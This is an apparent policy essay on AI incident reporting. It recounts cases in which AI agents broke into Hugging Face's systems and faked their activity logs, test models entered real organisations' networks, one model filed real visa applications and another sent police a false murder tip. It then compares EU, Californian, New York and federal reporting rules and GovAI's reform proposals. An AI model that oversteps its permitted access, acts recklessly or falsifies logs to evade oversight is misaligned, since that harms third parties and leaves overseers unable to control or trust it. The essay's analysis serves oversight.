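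Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, access to investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so they could explain much of what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so investigators need records that the system can't change.

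OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review and suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so complaints from them could not have revealed the harm.

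In that first account, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how well they pursue what people intend. The models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. After further investigation, Anthropic also found that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Better isolation alone would not correct those tendencies. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic added that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence where it needed several. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

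*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of the additional cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them. Catching the May application might have prevented the other 19.

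In July, another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Hoefer says Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic detected the tip, and a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten it.

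### Legal duties to report, as of December 2026

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally in force since August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
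| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier (the most advanced) models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US federal process | Incidents involving AI companies' models | Immediately | Announced in October 2026, with no stated penalties |

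Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The 60 wrongly held payments might not count unless they also involved, say, unlawful discrimination. Article 73 also requires developers to investigate. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. But the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

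California did not require a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to the model itself is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California Assembly analysis of the bill defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage on that scale.

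The fourth and last category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, as the faked logs seem to show. The category excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but this exclusion arguably does not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. The behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and this requirement is a stronger reason for the official's conclusion.

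Lawmakers narrowed the definition in late amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York's law creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding certain behaviour, can give a model an incentive to mislead investigators such as DIGIT's. An investigator should therefore treat a model's explanation of its own actions as a lead to check against the logs.

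The federal process began after Anthropic reported the visa applications. On 9 October, a White House task force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation for AI companies, but Aydogan notes that its statement mentioned no enforcement or penalties. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The federal process is therefore less settled than the word "mandatory" suggests.

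The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published a week later is broader than California's law in one respect. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits or controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The visa forms case would probably qualify. The guidance also covers near misses.

### GovAI's seven proposals

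GovAI wants lawmakers to make these changes to existing reporting rules:

1. Make reports of near misses mandatory.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish who is behind an AI agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting *safe harbours*, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
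7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have closed most of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Anthropic's review suggests that serious incidents are few, which would limit the burden that developers may object to. It found six relevant runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500, and the search took two days. Near misses could be far more numerous, depending on the definition. If every blocked attempt to open a website counted, a developer might have to file thousands of reports a week. NIST, NSA and CISA limit near misses to events with a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, but leave further work on severity scores for later. Until a common severity scale exists, regulators could ask for full reports on serious cases and monthly totals for the rest.

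Keeping records of tests should be relatively easy to justify, because a test run usually contains no customer's secrets. Storing more of the public's conversations does create a privacy risk, as Anthropic's engineers knew. Anthropic could search so many test runs because it had kept the records.

Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents were attacking it. Attribution will help less with open models, because someone who uses one to commit a crime has no reason to identify it.

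Legal exposure is a harder problem because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protection from liability that arises from reporting. The federal government may be moving in this direction. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

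Such protection should be narrow. A regulator could reduce its own fines for companies that promptly report unintentional failures, much as the FAA does for pilots. It should not cancel the claims of people whom the system harmed, because they would then lose compensation in exchange for the company's report. But reduced fines may not do much to encourage reporting by companies that mainly fear lawsuits. Nobody knows how large this effect is, so GovAI is right to suggest a trial before any permanent exemption.

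Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. But other developers can't learn from a report that stays in a regulator's files. The regulator could keep the full version, send other developers what they need to prevent similar incidents, and publish a summary once the weakness is repaired. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how they use the agreement.

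Secrecy can also undermine independent investigations. METR and Redwood Research were independent of OpenAI, but the agreed limits kept them from investigating the company's own failures. GovAI's third proposal will achieve little unless the investigator or the regulator decides which dates, records and decisions to examine.

Finally, the reports may go unread. New York City's consumer department missed most of the potential violations in the hiring audits it reviewed. An AI regulator with too few technical staff might do no better, and mandatory near-miss reports would add to its workload. GovAI's seventh proposal addresses this only if someone has the time and skill to check each repair. A regulator could publish how many reports it received, how many led to a change and how many of those changes it tested. If the last number stayed near zero, collecting more reports would waste effort.

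All seven proposals concern frontier AI developers, so none would require anyone to investigate the city's 60 wrongly held payments. That duty would have to come from the city's own monitoring plan, its contract with the developer or the law on public benefits.
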